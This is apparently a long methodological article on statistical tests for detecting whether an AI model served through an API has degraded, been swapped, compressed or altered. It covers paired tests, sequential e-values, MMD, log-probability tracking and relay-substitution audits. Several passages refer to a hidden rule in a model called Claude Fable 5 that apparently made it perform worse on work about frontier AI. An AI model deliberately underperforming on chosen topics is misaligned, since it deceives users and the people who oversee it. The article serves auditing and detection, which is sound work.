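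Repeated answers cause the same problem if the tester counts each one as a new question. In the example with 110 and 90 changed answers, if both versions of the model always repeat themselves exactly, five runs give 550 and 450 changed answers. McNemar's statistic rises from 2 to 10, although the tester has learned nothing new. Kübler and colleagues instead average the marks for each question and use a permutation test. A program randomly swaps or keeps the two versions' average marks on each question, then recalculates the overall gap. It repeats this thousands of times, and the p-value is the share of shuffled gaps at least as large as the real one.

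Answers from the same run may share conditions that affect their quality. If a server is overloaded for an hour, it can spoil many answers at once, so the changes are no longer independent of each other. Spreading the questions over several days reduces this risk.

### When the test has changed instead of the model

A low p-value means that something involved in producing or grading the answers has probably changed, but not necessarily the model. Customers often change their own setup without thinking of it as part of the test, for instance by rewording a prompt or updating a coding tool. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the same GPT models scored 4% to 25% higher in OpenAI's Codex program than with a bare command line.

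A model's score can also depend on the tester's computers. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports that changing the amount of computing resources moved scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, by up to 6 points. Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses limits on time, processing power and memory that were chosen with Anthropic's method to be generous enough not to affect the results.

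Benchmarks contain mistakes, and correcting them changes the scores. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, as they report in *Benchmarks as Software*. After they fixed the tasks, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, though the ranking hardly changed. They also note that the software a task depends on can change after the benchmark's release. The change may break the task, and an unchanged model will then fail it.

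If another language model marks the answers, that model can change too. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested this by giving a marking model stricter instructions. On one dataset, its average marks fell on four of five criteria, by 0.04 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answers were the same. Li's remedy is to have the current marking model keep re-marking a fixed set of 200 old answers, which people have already marked, while it monitors new ones. Since the old answers and their human marks don't change, a shift in the gap between human and machine marks suggests that the marking model has changed.

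A tester who has kept the original prompts, software and answers can run a similar check with little effort. If the March answers get lower marks under today's setup than they did in March, a change in the marking explains at least part of the drop. Re-marking old answers can't show whether a changed tool has made the model perform worse, so the tester also has to rerun the model with the March version of the tool.

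### Looking at the data again and again

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test planned in advance. If the model never changes, a customer who runs a fresh test every day for a month has about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance also rises above 5% if the customer adds each day's results to the earlier ones, tests the growing total, and stops at the first low p-value.

A common way to monitor a marking model is to re-test the most recent results at the 5% level after every new observation. In Li's simulations, this method raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another, although nothing had changed in any of them.

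Sequential tests allow this kind of repeated checking. Many of them use e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis. For example, a tester can start with a capital of 1 and bet half of the current capital that each changed answer went from right to wrong. The capital grows by half if it did and shrinks by half if it went from wrong to right. If the model is unchanged, the bets are fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check after every answer and raise the alarm at 20, and the false-alarm rate will stay within 5% however long the test runs.

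If 30 answers got worse and 10 got better, the capital ends at 1.5³⁰ × 0.5¹⁰, or about 187, so the tester would have raised the alarm before the end. If 110 got worse and 90 got better, the capital shrinks to almost nothing. Staking one tenth of the capital each time instead of half would have left about 2.7, still far below the 20 needed for an alarm. Detecting a small drop requires small stakes and a lot of data, and the tester has to set each stake before seeing the next result. Li's betting test raised false alarms in only about 3% of runs. It needed a median of about 500 items on one dataset and 555 on the other to detect that a slightly more lenient model had taken over the marking.

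Sequential tests also suit auditors, who often choose the next prompt based on earlier answers. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) points out that ordinary p-values rely on rigid assumptions about how the data were generated, whereas e-values control the rate of false alarms even if the tester changes the sampling during the test.

In January 2026, users on Hacker News discussed a website that tested Claude Code every day. A co-author of SWE-bench objected that it seemed to use only 50 tasks, once a day, and suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. With 50 tasks, the standard error of a daily score can be as high as 7 points. With 300 tasks and five runs, the part of the standard error due to sampling the answers is at most 1.3 points. The co-author named overloaded servers as one possible source of noise, but another user replied that a site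 like this ought to measure exactly that kind of decline. Averaging over the day would hide a drop that lasts only an hour. Although the tracker was too noisy to establish a small decline, there had been a real fault. A member of the Claude Code team reported in the same discussion that Anthropic had introduced it in the software around the model on 26 January and removed it on 28 January.

### Who complains

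False positives accumulate when many users each test a model once, just as they do when one user tests it many times. If 100,000 users each test an unchanged model at the 5% level, about 5,000 will wrongly conclude that it got worse, and their forum posts will look like thousands of independent confirmations.

The usual method, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 100,000 users, that means a p-value below 0.0000005. The programmer with the calendar function, whose request normally succeeds half the time, would need 21 failures in 21 tries to meet that threshold. A correction this strict would also miss most real drops.

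Repeating the test on new data is more practical. Suppose a hidden rule affects 100 of the 100,000 users, and each user's test has an 80% chance of detecting it. Everyone who finds a drop tests again with new questions, and those who find it twice test a third time:

| Tests failed in a row | Unaffected users | Affected users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,995 | 80 |
| 2 | 250 | 64 |
| 3 | 12 | 51 |

Fewer than 2% of people who report a drop after one test are right, compared with about 80% of those who report one after three tests. An investigator who looked only at the number of complaints would not have noticed the affected group.

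The new tests must leave out the answers that first raised suspicion. People tend to start testing after a bad day, and if they include that day's failures, even an unchanged model will seem to have declined. Testers should also decide in advance what counts as a failure, because anyone who tries enough measures (length, speed, number of refusals) will find one that has got worse.

### The winter of 2023

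In December 2023 many users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and some said it had been refusing tasks since Thanksgiving. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and wrote that the change "certainly isn't intentional", according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*. Some users suggested that the model had learned from its training text that people work less in December.

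Rob Lynch, who worked for a legal data company, tested this idea. He gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task 954 times, telling it half the time that it was May and half the time that it was December. The answers averaged 4,298 in length when the model was told it was May and 4,086 when it was told it was December, a difference of 5%. A t-test, which compares two averages, gave a p-value of about 0.0000002.

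Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, objected that the lengths do not follow the bell curve that the t-test assumes. He used a test without that assumption and found no significant difference, according to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* CIO Dive reported that other users also had trouble reproducing the result.

The objection about the bell curve is fairly weak. With 477 answers per group, the averages follow a bell curve quite closely unless a few extreme answers dominate, so the wrong choice of test is unlikely to explain such a small p-value. The failed replications are a more serious objection if they were large enough. Based on Lynch's figures, a repeat would need about 140 answers for each month to have an 80% chance of detecting the same difference.

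Lynch's 954 answers also all came from a single task. However low the p-value, the experiment could show only that the date affected the length of answers to that task, not that GPT-4 did less work in December in general. Lynch didn't measure quality either, and a shorter program may be just as good.

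## Testing whether the served model has changed

If a provider switches to another model or compresses the weights, word choice usually shifts, even in answers that stay correct. A benchmark doesn't measure this shift because it scores each answer only as right or wrong. A tester can look for the shift without grading the answers, and so can use prompts that have no right answer.

Statisticians call testing whether a served model has changed a two-sample problem. The tester sends the same prompts to a reference and to the service, then asks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same probability distribution. The reference can be a copy of the model on the tester's own computer, the developer's official service, or the same service at an earlier date. The null hypothesis is P = Q, where P is the distribution of the reference's answers and Q is the distribution of the service's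 answers.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Long answers hardly ever repeat word for word, so it doesn't help to count how often each one appears in the two samples. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead compares how similar the answers are. It uses a kernel, a function k that gives the similarity of any two answers to the same prompt. If y and y′ are independent answers from the reference, and z and z′ from the service, then

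MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where E is the average over all possible draws. The first two terms measure similarity within each source and the last measures similarity between them. If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. A small example can use letters instead of tokens. A tester asks two sources to name an animal with three letters, four times each:

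- Reference: cat, cat, rat, bat
- Service: dog, dog, hog, cow

"Cat" and "rat" match in two positions, "cat" and "cow" in one, and "cat" and "dog" in none. The six pairs within the reference have 13 matches, an average of 2.17, and the six pairs within the service have 10, an average of 1.67. The 16 pairs that take one word from each source have two matches, an average of 0.125. The estimated MMD is therefore 2.17 + 1.67 − 2 × 0.125, or about 3.58.

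A permutation test shows whether chance could explain a value that large. If the null hypothesis is true, the source of each word makes no difference, so the tester can pool the eight words and split them again into two labelled groups of four. There are 70 ways to do this. Only the original split and its mirror image give a value as high as 3.58, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. Larger samples have too many splits to list, so a program tries random ones.

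All eight answers are correct, so a benchmark would have given both sources full marks. But the Hamming kernel misses some differences because it compares each position separately. It can't distinguish a source that answers "at" and "in" equally often from one that answers "an" and "it" equally often, since both use the same letters equally often in each position. Some other kernels can detect any difference, but they may need far more samples.

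### The first audit of commercial services

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) applied this test to language models. In simulations, they compared five open models with compressed and watermarked versions of themselves. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text.) They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and an average of 10 answers per prompt. The test had a median power of 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate.

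That figure is for a tester who can see the tokens, but many services return only text. When Gao and colleagues compared answers character by character, the test always detected 4-bit compression of Llama 3.1 8B. It detected 8-bit compression only 7% of the time, hardly more than the false-alarm rate.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests from summer 2024 of 31 endpoints, each being one model as offered by one provider. The endpoints came from nine companies and served four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that did not match those produced by the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

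Perplexity failed every test. The gap between its version of Llama 3 8B and Meta's was about as large as the gap between Meta's version and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. But Perplexity's answers also varied less than the reference's, and a lower temperature could have that effect without any change to the weights. Together AI had disclosed that it used compression, yet its endpoints passed every test, which fits the low power against mild compression. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper discloses this and adds that no provider saw the results before publication.)

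### Watching a service over time

A single audit covers only the day of the test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that testing one model every hour for a year at GPT-4.1 prices would cost about $146 with the MMD test and 14 cents with the paper's own method.

It relies on log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, which some services return along with the text. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Repeating the request averages out the rounding noise. If a_i and b_i are the average log-probabilities of token i in two periods, and n is the number of tokens seen, the test statistic is

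S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

and a permutation test turns it into a p-value. One token is usually enough because fine-tuning and compression alter weights throughout the model, which shifts the probabilities even for an unrelated prompt. In trials on five small open models, the method detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning and the removal of about one weight in a thousand. LoRA add-ons that had received only a little training were much harder to detect. An add-on trained to weaken answers noticeably would probably be easier to find.

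Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody can tell how many of the 37 were false alarms. The method also requires log-probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned them.

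Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the text. Their method, B3IT, uses border inputs, which are prompts where the two most likely first tokens are practically tied. If d is the gap between the two tokens' scores and T is the temperature, the leading token beats its rival with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

In an exact tie, d is 0 and p is 50% at any temperature. If a tiny change to the model raises d to 0.01, p rises to only 50.25% at temperature 1, but to more than 99.99% at temperature 0.001. So at very low temperatures, a prompt that used to produce either of two tokens will almost always produce the same one after the change.

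To find border inputs, the tester sends many random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding makes them common enough that about three quarters of 131 endpoints had at least one. The tester then collects 50 answers to each border input as a reference and compares later answers with them.

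The simplest rule is to raise an alarm if a token appears in only one of the two samples. With only three new answers, this would cause many false alarms, because when two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will match a quarter of the time even if the model hasn't changed. Chauvin and colleagues therefore average the differences in token frequencies over five prompts. In trials on nine open models, this method distinguished changed from unchanged models about as well as the MMD test, and cost $2.20 a year instead of $67.

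They also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight shifts, counting only those that lasted at least four days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these, in which the company had begun answering requests for an older Mistral model with a different, larger one. Customers who didn't read the changelog would not have been notified.

Stability Monitor, which Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe, uses the same prompts for every model, so it can compare providers as well as dates. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests and converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents its content. It then calculates the energy distance between two rounds of answers:

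2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

Here X and X′ are vectors from one round, Y and Y′ are vectors from the other, and |X − Y| is the distance between two vectors. The structure is the same as in MMD, but with distances instead of similarities. A permutation test gives a p-value for each round, and e-values combine the rounds into one running test.

In controlled trials, the system detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit compression in the next round. It took 18 rounds to detect a change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about the provider Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed, so the alarm was correct even though Parasail had not withheld anything.

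### When honest services differ

Providers can legitimately serve the same model with different settings. They choose a default temperature, may add a system prompt, and may apply penalties that make the model less likely to repeat words, all of which change the model's output. If the tester compares a service with a single reference, a low p-value may mean only that the provider chose different settings.

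In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran five genuine models under six combinations of role prompt, temperature and added documents, and compared each with its reference. The MMD test flagged the genuine model as changed in 29 of the 30 cases.

The remedy is a composite null hypothesis. Let C be the set of permitted configurations, and P_c the distribution of answers when the provider runs the claimed model under configuration c. The null hypothesis is then

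Q = P_c for some c in C

The tester raises an alarm only if none of the permitted configurations can explain the answers. Gao and colleagues did this with two configurations, full-precision and 16-bit weights, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both.

The choice of C is partly a judgment about what providers owe their customers. If C includes 4-bit weights, the test will not flag this compression, even if it makes answers worse. If C includes a system prompt that requires short answers, like the one that lowered Claude Code's scores in April 2026, the test will not flag it either. A larger C also makes real substitutions harder to detect, because the threshold has to allow for the most unusual permitted configuration.

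### API-TAIL, step by step

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for a large composite null. The test targets partial substitution, in which the provider answers only some requests with a cheaper model. The idea is that a permitted setting shifts all the answers together, whereas a substitute adds individual answers that remain unusual for the claimed model. The tester needs the claimed model's weights, but from the service needs only the text of one answer to each of about 200 prompts.

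In the first step, the tester runs the claimed model over each answer to see how surprising it is. The surprisal of a token is s_t = −ln q_t, where q_t is the probability that the model gives to that token at temperature T. Let H_t be the average surprisal the model would expect at that position and σ_t² its variance. The score of the whole answer is

z(T) = Σ_t (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ_t σ_t²)

For example, if a model chooses between two options at each of 20 positions and gives the rarer one a probability of 10%, a typical answer will contain the rarer option about twice and have a z of about 0. An answer that contains it seven times has a z of 3.7.

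The second step fits one temperature to the whole batch. The program tries values from 0.30 to 1.80 and picks the one at which the scores add up most nearly to zero:

T̂ = argmin_T |Σ_r z_r(T)|

where r runs over the answers. If every answer in the example uses the rarer option about four times, the best fit is a temperature of around 1.5, which raises that option's probability to about 19%. The answer with seven rarer tokens now has a z of only 1.9 and no longer stands out. An answer with 12 still has a z of 4.7.

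The third step counts the answers that remain unusual:

K = number of answers with z_r(T̂) > 3

To decide how many are too many, the tester generates answers with the genuine model under 16 to 19 permitted configurations, including different temperatures, penalties, a default system prompt and compressed weights. For each configuration c, simulated audits give a value of K that honest batches exceed at most 5% of the time. The threshold τ is the largest of these values:

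τ = max_c q_0.95(K | c)

The test flags a service only if the number of unusual answers, K, is greater than a threshold, τ. The thresholds ranged from 5 to 8 unusual answers out of 200.

Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 commercial endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. They classed these endpoints as honest based on the providers' documentation and a short check that the temperature setting worked. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. Without the penalties in C, the test would have flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits with short answers.

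To measure power, they mixed answers from real substitute models into answers from the genuine one. These are the results when a substitute wrote 10% of 200 answers:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Power, up to 30 tokens | Power, up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
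| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The test almost always catches a model from another family but often misses the previous release of the same model. The two rows for Qwen3.6-27B involve the same substitute, so whether the test detects a substitute can depend on how the provider runs it. For long answers from the developer's platform, the test's power stayed at or below 7% even when the substitute wrote a quarter of the answers.

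Two older methods, the MMD test and RUT, did worse. RUT ranks each answer among 100 answers that the genuine model gives to the same prompt. Mei and colleagues adapted both methods and set their thresholds with the same permitted configurations. Both had zero power against 10% substitution in the main trials, which used short answers. The MMD test had only two answers per prompt in those trials, far fewer than Gao and colleagues used, but it also detected nothing in a separate check with ten answers per prompt, even at 25% substitution. This is probably because both methods test the batch as a whole, and some permitted settings change the whole batch more than a few dozen answers from another model do.

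API-TAIL can still flag a provider that uses the right weights. One provider openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged its Qwen endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A flagged service differs from everything in C, but it has not necessarily switched models.

### Auditing without the weights

API-TAIL works only if the tester can download the claimed model. Many customers buy access to closed models through relays, companies that pass requests on to other providers, often at a discount. A relay can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. To check this, a tester can use the developer's official service as the reference. Three methods from 2026 do so with different kinds of question:

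| | KBF | IRIS | Distributional fingerprint auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Obscure numerical facts | Random digits or strings | Choices from a short list |
| Samples needed beforehand | Official service | Official service and likely substitutes | Official service; likely substitutes only to name one |
| Size of an audit | 105 to 681 questions, several per request | Set by a pilot study; 80 requests in the main trial | 250 requests |
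| Partial substitution | 95% power when a budget model answers 15–34% of requests | 85% average power at 30%, for distinguishable pairs | Estimates of the share, in simulations only |
| Genuine model under changed settings | 0 of 30 flagged | 6 of 30 flagged | Often flagged |

KBF, the method of Fang and colleagues, uses questions about moderately obscure facts, such as the year a minor bridge opened. The reference model answers these questions consistently, sometimes with the same wrong number, while other models give different answers. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, and even the reference's answers vary when the facts are very obscure. The tester stores the reference's answers, then asks it the same questions again to measure how often its answers change. A binomial test checks whether the relay's answers differ from the stored ones more often than a cautious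 upper estimate of that rate allows.

Across 16 models, KBF detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same price class or a cheaper one, and flagged none of the 16 genuine models. In a field test of 28 endpoints on six relay platforms, it flagged seven. Six of these were presented as Claude models, though two were close to the threshold. The clearest case was a relay whose supposed Claude Opus 4.6 gave answers that differed from the stored ones 47.9% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the official model.

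Fang and colleagues also looked at seven platforms that sell the same Claude models at both a low and a high price. For Opus, KBF flagged the cheap version on five platforms and the expensive version on one. This suggests that the difference is related to price, but it doesn't show what the relays did.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method that relies on language models being bad at producing random output. When asked for a random string of digits, each model produces certain digits and patterns more often than chance would. A classifier learns these tendencies from labelled samples and flags answers that would be unusual for the claimed model. The paper calls these answers "tells".

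The number of requests needed depends on how different the two models are. If the claimed model almost never produces a tell, a single one is strong evidence. Let ε be the share of requests that go to the substitute, q the share of the substitute's answers that are tells, and δ the acceptable risk of missing the substitution. The number of requests needed is then about

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

With ε = 10%, q = 1 and δ = 5%, that makes 30 requests, and halving ε doubles the number. But if both models often produce the same strings, the tester has to detect a small change in how often those strings appear, and halving ε roughly quadruples the number. Zhang and colleagues tested 272 pairs of commercial models and set aside 54 as too similar to distinguish reliably, many of them pairs of closely related models. The 85% average power in the table applies to the other 218.

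The IRIS paper deliberately ignores changes in temperature and reasoning effort, arguing that a relay that bills by the token gains nothing from them. That makes sense for relays, but a provider that charges a flat subscription saves money when the model reasons less. Compression can still trigger an alarm. In a comparison of providers that all served the same open model, IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers, which the paper attributes to compression and differences in low-level software.

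Distributional fingerprint auditing, which Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, propose, asks a model to pick a number, letter or colour from a list. It repeats five such questions 50 times each and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official service. A chi-squared test, which compares two sets of counts, gives a p-value p_j for each question. The Cauchy combination test then merges the p-values:

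T = (1/5) Σ_j tan(π(½ − p_j)),  p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

If one question gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.005, so one revealing question can outweigh four uninformative ones. In a closer study of four models, Miao and colleagues found that this method distinguished the genuine model from 15 possible substitutes in more than 99.5% of audits. Each audit cost less than five cents.

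The method compares the served model with a single reference configuration, so it can flag the genuine model when its settings differ. When the genuine DeepSeek Flash was told, for example, to answer directly or in lower case, the test flagged it at least 99% of the time. A tester therefore has to rule out a hidden system prompt before accusing a relay of substituting another model.

All three methods can estimate how much traffic goes to a substitute. KBF and IRIS do it by comparing three rates: a, the share of unusual answers from the official service, q, the share from the substitute, and f, the share from the relay. The estimate is

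ε = (f − a) / (q − a)

If the rate is 4% for the genuine model, 54% for the substitute and 14% for the relay, the substitute answers about 20% of requests. The fingerprint method looks for the mixture of two stored distributions that best fits the relay's answers. In simulations of an even split, its typical error was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and 3 points with 200. Errors would probably be larger in practice, because Miao and colleagues generated the simulated answers from the same stored distributions they used for the estimate.

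The estimates apply only to the tester's own requests. A relay that detects an audit can send those requests to the genuine model and keep sending the rest to a substitute. Requests for random digits or a colour from a list are easy to detect. KBF's questions look more ordinary, and the tester can generate new ones, but a relay could still detect a sudden series of questions about obscure facts.

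### What the tests miss

With a closed model, the official service is the only reference, so these methods can detect a change made by a relay but not one made by the developer. A customer who suspects the developer can only compare the service's current answers with earlier ones, which someone must have collected before the change. The hidden rule in Claude Fable 5 was present at release, so there were no earlier answers from the model to compare against. Independent evidence would have to come from inside the company, for instance from attested hardware, which certifies the software it runs.

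A proven difference in text may also have little to do with quality. When Gao and colleagues compared versions of the same models on programming problems, the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. One change detected by log-probability tracking seems to have affected only how tokens appeared as text, since the probabilities stayed the same.

A test can also miss a real change. If a provider makes answers stop earlier, the first token may stay the same, and a test of that token alone will not detect the change. Miao and colleagues switch reasoning off or set it as low as possible during audits. Such a test could miss a cut in the default reasoning effort, like the one in Claude Code in March 2026, because the auditor's setting replaces the default.

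Changes that affect only rare requests are the hardest to find. The Fable 5 rule applied to work on frontier AI, so asking the model to pick a colour would never have triggered it. Ordinary requests chosen at random would hardly ever have triggered it, so they would be unlikely to produce the six or more unusual answers that API-TAIL needs to raise an alarm. To find such a rule, the tester has to guess its subject and choose prompts about it.

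## Using paired prompts to find what sets off the drop

Random requests are a poor way to find a rule as narrow as the one in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. If a tester draws n requests at random from all traffic, the chance that at least one of them sets off such a rule is

1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ

The tester would need about 10,000 requests to raise that chance to 95%, and would then probably have a handful of mediocre answers among thousands of normal ones. Comparing average scores from before and after the rule was introduced is even less practical. If the rule cuts the success rate on affected requests from 80% to 60%, the overall score falls by 0.006 percentage points. The tester would need about 700 million requests in each period for an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

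A tester who correctly guesses which subject sets off the drop needs far fewer tasks. With about 80 tasks on that subject and 80 on other subjects, the chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% is about 80%. But questions about training large models may be harder than questions about calendars, in which case a lower score would not be a sign of deliberate withholding. Paired prompts are meant to solve this problem by using two requests of equal difficulty that differ only in the suspected trigger.

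### From housing tests to prompts

Researchers and community groups in the United States have used paired tests to detect housing discrimination since the 1950s, and others have used them to study hiring. *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey* (Ross, 2002) describes the usual design. Two testers, one white and one from a minority, pose as applicants of similar age, income and family status and ask about the same home. Each records the visit without talking to the other, and a third person compares the records.

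A single difference between two visits may be due to luck, for instance because the agent was busy the second time. In a 2012 study of the rental market, agents told the white tester about more homes in 27.5% of tests and the Black tester about more homes in 18.5%, according to figures reproduced by NLIHC, a US housing organisation. They treated both alike in the other 54%. The 27.5%, called the gross measure, includes differences due to luck. Subtracting the 18.5% gives the net measure, 9 points. McNemar's test likewise compares the answers that got worse with those that got better.

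The net measure assumes that agents treat the minority tester better only by chance. Ross points out that this can be wrong, because an agent may avoid showing a white customer a home in a minority neighbourhood. In a "sandwich test", two white testers and one minority tester visit the same agent. Race can't explain a difference between the two white testers, so comparing their results directly measures how much visits vary by chance.

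The two people in a paired test always differ in ways the researchers have not matched, and economists disagree about how much this matters. In *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, Oh and Yinger (2015) explain that e-mail tests avoid the problem because the researcher writes the message and assigns the sender's name at random.

Prompts, like e-mails and unlike people, can be made identical except for one detail. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), for example, describes an experiment that put a line such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" before an otherwise identical request. If the suspected trigger is a detail of this kind, the tester can keep the task the same. But if the trigger is the subject of the task, changing it may also change the difficulty, and the design has to allow for that.

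### A protocol for paired prompts

1. Write matched tasks. The programmer from the calendar example could ask for a function that merges overlapping bookings of meeting rooms, and for one that merges overlapping reservations of chips for training a large language model. The same code solves both, and the same automatic tests can mark it. Some subjects allow only a rough match. For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), researchers paired 32 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party with Western parallels, such as the Tiananmen and Kent State shootings. They left three prompts out of part of the analysis because the pairs differed in other ways too.

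2. Add placebo pairs, which differ in a harmless detail of about the same length and prominence as the suspected trigger. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, show why. They gave two models programming problems along with one of 18 irrelevant descriptions of the user. On average, the descriptions lowered the share of correct programs from Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.54 percentage points, whereas GPT-OSS-120B did 3.4% to 5.7% better with every one of them. A tester who tried only one description could easily have mistaken the effect of having any description at all for a reaction to its content. The placebo pairs have the same role as the second white tester in a sandwich test.

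3. Write each pair in several paraphrases, because a model may react to the wording and not the subject. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), replacing one phrase with another changed the accuracy of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, by 85 percentage points. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives an example from programming: whether a model misstated a function's range depended on whether the parameters had the names "max" and "min" or "a" and "b". Other edits that had seemed just as promising hardly changed the behaviour they were supposed to explain.

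4. Send the requests in random order, with both versions mixed together over the same hours. An overloaded server will then affect both about equally. Each request should start a new session, with the same settings and the same type of account, so that earlier messages can't influence the answer. Two nearly identical requests in quick succession may reveal the test. Housing researchers have the same problem and leave some time between contacts. In e-mail tests, they sometimes send each agent only one message and compare averages across agents. A tester with several accounts can likewise send only one version of each task from each account, though this adds noise if the accounts differ.

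5. Mark the answers without knowing which version produced them. Automatic tests do this by default. If people or another model do the marking, the tester should first remove words that reveal the version, including those in code comments. The researchers behind *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of how models respond to stated identities, published the labels of two raters, the scoring rules and the key that linked the blinded answers to their prompts.

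6. Write down the analysis before collecting the data. The plan should fix the number of tasks, the measure of quality, the treatment of refusals and the comparisons that count. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) lists 40 comparisons between prompts and marks 28 of them as planned. It adjusts the p-values with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. In one comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 18 of 20 flawed problems instead of 15. The p-value was 0.38 before the adjustment and 1 after it, so the apparent improvement is no evidence of a real effect.

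7. Repeat the test on new tasks. The second set should test only the subject that had the largest drop in the first, with the same rules for marking and analysis.

### A worked example with a comparison model

Even careful matching can leave one version slightly harder. A comparison model, which answers the same prompts but which the tester has no reason to suspect, helps to measure this difference. Suppose there are 200 tasks in each of the four groups, with these success rates:

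| | Neutral tasks | Suspected topic | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Comparison model | 78% | 74% | 4 points |

The comparison model also does a little worse on the suspected topic, so the tasks there are probably a little harder. The method called difference-in-differences subtracts its drop from the suspect model's:

(80 − 60) − (78 − 74) = 16 points

If the four groups are independent, the variances of their scores add up, and the standard error is

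SE = √[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.78 × 0.22 + 0.74 × 0.26) / 200]

or about 6.2 points. Dividing 16 by 6.2 gives a z of about 2.6 and a p-value of about 0.01. The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 28 points, so the excess drop is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Because both models answer the same matched pairs, the tester can also calculate the excess drop for each pair and average the results, which usually gives a smaller standard error.

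If the tester tried ten topics and picked this one because it had the lowest p-value, Holm's method would raise that value to about 0.1. The tester therefore needs the fresh set, which should be larger than the first. Even if the true excess drop is 16 points, another 200 tasks per group would give only about a 75% chance of a p-value below 0.05. About 315 per group would raise that chance to 90%.

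The result can also depend on the scale used. The suspect model's odds of success (successes divided by failures) fall from 4 to 1.5, and the comparison model's fall from about 3.5 to 2.8. Testing the ratio of these changes gives a z of 2.3 and a p-value of about 0.02. The conclusion is the same here, but it may not be if the two models start from very different scores. A model that solves 10% of neutral tasks can't drop by 20 points. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), models had to identify which text a teenager had written. Misleading context clearly hurt the most accurate model but had no detectable effect on the three weakest, which were already close to guessing. The paper attributes this to a floor effect. The comparison model should therefore score about as well as the suspect on neutral tasks.

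The comparison model makes two innocent explanations unlikely. If the tasks on that topic were much harder for every model, or if the marking program marked correct answers on it wrong, both models' scores would have dropped by similar amounts.

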